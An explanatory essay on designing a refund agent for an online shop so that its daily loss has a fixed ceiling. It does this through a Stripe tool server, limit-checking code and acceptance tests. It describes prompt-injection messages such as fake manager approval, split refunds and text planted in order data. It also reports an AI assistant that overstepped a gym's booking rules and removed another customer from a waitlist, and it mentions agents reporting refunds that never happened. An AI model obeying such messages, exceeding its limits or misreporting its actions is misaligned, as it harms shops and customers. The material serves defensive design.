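In this invented example, an online shop wants an agent to answer customers' messages and issue small refunds without waiting for staff. The agent may refund up to $50 on an order and make up to 20 refunds a day. A person handles anything beyond those limits. The shop takes payments through Stripe, and the example follows Stripe's actual rules. The shop has $60,000 in its available Stripe balance, and $2 million of its past card payments are still refundable.

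The agent reads strangers' text, looks up private orders and sends money out. It therefore has all three properties in Meta's Rule of Two, and the shop needs a reliable check between a customer's message and its money. It considers four designs:

1. The agent has a shell and the shop's secret Stripe key.
2. The agent has the same shell and key, plus a skill that states the two limits.
3. The agent has no shell. A tool server holds the key, offers `get_order`, `refund_order` and `ask_staff`, and enforces the limits.
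4. The agent has the same tool server, plus a skill that explains the refund policy, such as which damaged goods qualify.

### The largest possible daily loss

The calculation assumes that the model makes the worst calls it can, whether by mistake or because a hostile message misled it.

If the agent has the shell and the secret key, the loss has no fixed limit. Stripe's *Restricted API keys* warns that anyone who holds a secret key can do anything in the account, including creating charges and triggering payouts. Refunds come out of the available balance, according to Stripe's *Refund and cancel payments*, so the agent could refund $60,000 on the first day. Stripe holds further card refunds until more money arrives, so the agent could also commit the shop's future income to refunding up to the remaining $1.94 million. It could then charge customers for things they never bought, and the shop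 would owe them that money too.

A restricted key narrows this by letting the shop choose no access, read access or write access for each kind of record. The shop can therefore create a key that can issue refunds but can't create charges or payouts. The ceiling is then $2 million. The permissions don't cover amounts, so the key can't limit a refund to $50. Stripe returns refunds only to the original payment method, which stops a thief from sending the money to another card, but a dishonest customer could still keep a $3,000 camera and get a refund.

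Stating the limits in a skill doesn't reduce the largest possible loss. OWASP's *Agentic Skills Top 10* (2026), a list of risks from a software-security organisation, points out that skills run with the host agent's full privileges. Stripe will accept a $500 refund from the agent's key whatever SKILL.md contains. Even a model that always tries to obey can exceed the daily limit, because an agent that handles 30 conversations in separate sessions has no shared count of its refunds. The written rule does lower the expected loss, since it probably prevents most oversized refunds on an ordinary day.

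The tool server refuses any call that breaks a limit, so the largest daily loss is 20 × $50 = $1,000.

| Design | Largest possible daily loss |
|---|---|
| Shell with the secret key | $60,000 at once and more later, with no fixed ceiling |
| The same shell, with a skill that states the limits | The same |
| Tool server that enforces the limits | $1,000 |
| Tool server with a skill that explains the policy | $1,000 |

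The $1,000 covers only refunds. Stripe also keeps its fee for the original payment and may charge for the refund. The agent could lose $1,000 every day until somebody notices, so a shop that reviews its refunds once a week risks $7,000. An attacker who uses up the day's 20 refunds also leaves honest customers waiting for staff.

### Making the limit hold

The server has to count carefully for this calculation to be right. Suppose customers write to the agent from their accounts on the shop's website. The refund tool could then work like this:

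```
def refund_order(order_id, amount, request_id):
    customer = logged_in_customer()
    with lock:
        if seen(request_id):
            return status(request_id)
        order = find_order(order_id, owner=customer)
        if order is None or amount <= 0:
            refuse()
        total = earlier_refunds(order) + amount
        if in_dollars(total, order.currency) > 50:
            refuse()
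        if refunds_in_last_24_hours() >= 20:
            refuse()
        record(request_id, order, amount)
    return send_to_stripe(request_id)
```

The server adds up earlier refunds because Stripe allows several partial refunds on one payment. Without that line, four $50 refunds could return all of a $200 order. The server counts refunds over the last 24 hours because a counter that resets at midnight would allow 20 refunds just before midnight and 20 just after, or $2,000 within minutes. The lock makes the server finish checking and recording one request before starting the next. Otherwise, it could check requests from two conversations while 19 refunds are on record and approve both. The server records each refund before contacting Stripe, so a lost reply can't leave a refund uncounted.

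The shop could also enforce a limit in Stripe, outside the tool server. Stripe's *Set up two-party approvals* describes rules that block an action or hold it for a reviewer, depending on the amount, who requested it and how many requests came before. The shop could block refunds from the agent's key if they exceed $50 or if the agent has already made 20 that day. This would limit even the shell design to $1,000 a day, if the key can write only refunds. But the amount condition applies to each refund, so it wouldn't enforce the per-order limit. Only one active rule can apply to an action, so the shop also couldn't block large refunds while sending the twenty-first small one to a reviewer.

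Stripe's MCP server wouldn't give the shop its $50 limit automatically. Its `stripe_api_write` tool creates refunds and makes many other kinds of changes, according to Stripe's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*. If the agent connects with a staff member's login, a person has to confirm each refund in Stripe's dashboard. If it uses a key Stripe has tagged as an agent's, a default rule sends every refund to a reviewer. Both are safer than using an unchecked key, but the shop would have to relax the default rule before the agent could issue small refunds alone. Stripe announced that its MCP server would stop accepting full-access secret keys in December 2026.

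### A partial refund in another currency

A customer in London paid £120 for six mugs, and one arrived broken. She has since moved to France and asks for a refund for one mug, in euros, to her new card. At an illustrative rate of $1.30 to the pound, the £20 mug cost $26, so the refund is within the limit.

The agent can't do exactly what she asks. Stripe takes the refund amount in the currency of the original payment and sends the money to the original card. Another payment company, Checkout.com, also refunds only in the original currency, according to *Refund a payment with a reference*. The agent should refund £20 to the old card and explain why. If that card has expired, its issuer will usually credit the replacement.

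Stripe takes the refund amount in pence, so an agent that enters 20 rather than 2000 refunds 20p instead of £20. If the agent leaves the amount out, Stripe refunds the full £120. The money takes roughly 5 to 10 business days to appear, so the agent shouldn't promise it for tomorrow. The agent also has to know whether the shop's policy covers a single broken mug.

With a shell, the agent can look up Stripe's documentation and make the correct refund. It can also try to satisfy the request literally, for instance by sending a separate payment in euros from the shop's account. *Agent Action Authorization Bypass*, from the finance-industry group FINOS, describes a similar risk, in which a customer-service agent that should only check balances finds an interface for transferring money. In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to a news report of a comparable incident,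 in which an AI assistant used a gym's booking system to book classes further ahead than the gym allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list, which its user hadn't approved and it couldn't undo.

The skill that states a $50 limit gives no rule for refunds in pounds. A £45 refund is worth $58.50, which exceeds the limit, but the model would have to convert the amount itself to detect this.

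The tool server can handle the request only if its designer thought about currencies. If `refund_order` accepts only dollar payments, the agent has to pass the customer to staff, which is slow but safe. A worse design compares the raw amount with the limit of 5,000 cents. It would accept 5,000 pence (£50), which is worth $65, and the largest daily loss would rise to $1,300 without anyone changing the limit. The code above avoids this by converting to dollars first. When it refuses a larger request, it should also return an explanation, such as "This order was paid in pounds, and the most you can refund is £38.46."

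The policy skill gives the agent the information it needs to reply well: the shop refunds single broken items, the money goes back to the original card in pounds, and the agent should use `ask_staff` to get a staff reply for a customer who insists on another method. Adding the skill doesn't let the agent issue any refunds it couldn't issue before.

### Supabase's server and skill

The database company Supabase provides a real example of this combination. Its MCP server lets an agent run queries and change the structure of a database, and its skill, released in April 2026, contains security rules and recommended procedures. Supabase (2026) tested four agents on six tasks each, and a language model judged how completely the agents did the work.

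| What the agent had | Opus 4.6 in Claude Code | Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code | GPT-5.4 in Codex | GPT-5.4 Mini in Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tools or skill | 58% | 46% | 71% | 42% |
| MCP server | 50% | 58% | 71% | 63% |
| MCP server and skill | 67% | 71% | 88% | 71% |

Adding the skill raised scores by 8 to 17 points over the server alone. The individual figures are rough because each condition had only six tasks, but all four rose. *Combine Skills and MCP to Close the Context Gap* (Rodrigues, 2026), the write-up of a talk by a Supabase engineer, notes that Supabase didn't test the skill without the server.

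In one task, the agent had to create a view, a saved query that behaves like a table, over data in which each user could see only their own rows. By default, a view can run with its creator's permissions and so show everyone's rows. With only the server, the agent created a view that exposed the data, but with the skill it added the setting that prevents this. The server's documentation search could have supplied the same fact, but Supabase found that agents without the skill never used the search. Agents also skipped the skill's separate security file, so the company moved those rules into SKILL.md.

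The refund shop can put its most important rule in code because the rule is a number. Supabase's tools, by contrast, let the agent run almost any database command, so security depends partly on whether the agent follows the skill. Supabase also has the agent run a program that looks for known security problems before it finalises a change. For matters of judgement, such as whether a mug really arrived broken, the shop depends on its skill and its staff, much as Supabase does.

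### OWASP and government guidance

OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* supports enforcing the limit outside the model. It advises developers to put authorisation in the systems that carry out the action and to check every request against policy there, instead of letting the model decide. Excessive agency rose from sixth on OWASP's 2025 list to third in the 2026 edition, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

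*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) lists most of the ways the refund agent could go wrong. A hostile message can change the agent's goal, the agent can misuse a legitimate tool, and a leaked key can give it too much access. The list also includes polished explanations that persuade people to approve harmful actions. Stripe lets an agent attach a reason to an approval request, so the reviewer should compare that reason with the order's records before approving.

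*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, May 2026) is joint guidance from six government agencies in Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It describes a support agent whose permissions the system checks only at startup. An attacker takes over a scheduling component, uses the old permissions to reach account functions, and moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. The refund server avoids relying on old permissions by checking the customer, the order and both limits on every call.

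The guidance also says that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need a person's approval. Stating the limits in a skill breaks this rule, because the model then judges whether a refund is small enough to make without approval. A stricter recommendation is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Refunds under a firm $1,000 limit arguably qualify as low-risk, but customers' orders contain private data. The shop should therefore have `get_order` return only what the agent needs, such as the items, prices and delivery date, and only for the customer who is logged in.

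### Acceptance tests

The shop can run these tests in a Stripe sandbox, which has no real money, before the agent answers its first customer.

1. **Send forbidden calls directly to the server.** A script requests $50.01, a second refund that takes an order over the limit, a twenty-first refund, a refund on another customer's order and £50 on an order in pounds. It also sends two requests at once when 19 refunds are on record, and repeats a request after a simulated timeout. No model takes part, so the results don't depend on whether a model happened to behave well. A single forbidden refund means the shop can't launch.

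2. **Look for ways around the server.** A tester searches the agent's environment for the Stripe key, a shell or another tool that can create refunds. If one exists, the first test has measured only one of the agent's routes to the money.

3. **Repeat ordinary requests and check the payment records.** The set should include refunds the agent should make, refunds it should decline and unusual cases such as the broken mug. After each run, a program compares the order, amount and currency in Stripe with the expected result, as Alier Forment and colleagues did with GitHub. It also checks the reply to the customer, because an agent may report a refund that the server refused. A refund that Stripe has accepted can still fail later, so the program has to follow its status too. Ten runs of each request allow the shop to calculate pass^k, the chance that *k* attempts all succeed.

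4. **Include hostile messages.** Some should claim a manager's approval, some should ask the agent to split a large refund into small ones, and others should arrive inside text that `get_order` returns, such as a delivery note. The agent passes if it makes no refund that the policy forbids, even one below $50. If 100 attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be about 3%, so a clean result doesn't justify removing the server's limits.

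5. **Run everything again after any change to the model, the skill or the server.** The skill may help one model more than another, and a small change to the server can break the currency conversion. The tests should also run without the skill.

The result of a failed test usually points to a particular part of the design.

| Result | Choice to reconsider |
|---|---|
| The server allows a forbidden refund | The server's code; a better skill or model won't fix this |
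| The agent can reach Stripe another way | The tools and credentials in its environment |
| Refunds stay within the limits but break the policy | The skill, and then whether staff should approve refunds |
| The agent doesn't open the skill | The skill's description, or moving its main rules into the tool definition |
| The agent reports refunds that don't exist | The server's replies, and then the model |
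| Staff receive many routine requests | The refund tool, which may need another field or currency |
| The agent does equally well without the skill | Whether to keep the skill |
| Results fall after a model update | The new model; the shop can return to the old one while it investigates |

If 2% of hostile messages win a small refund, an attacker needs about 1,000 messages to use up the day's 20 refunds, and a program can easily send that many. The shop can limit how many messages each customer sends, lower the refund limit or have staff approve refunds. Giving the agent more instructions may lower the 2%, but the shop should assume that a persistent attacker can still get the full $1,000.

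The government guidance recommends giving agents more autonomy in stages. The shop could start with Stripe's default rule, under which a person reviews every refund, and compare the agent's requests with the reviewers' decisions. It could then let the agent issue refunds of up to $10 without review, with a maximum daily loss of $200, and raise the limit to $50 only if the payment records show few mistakes.
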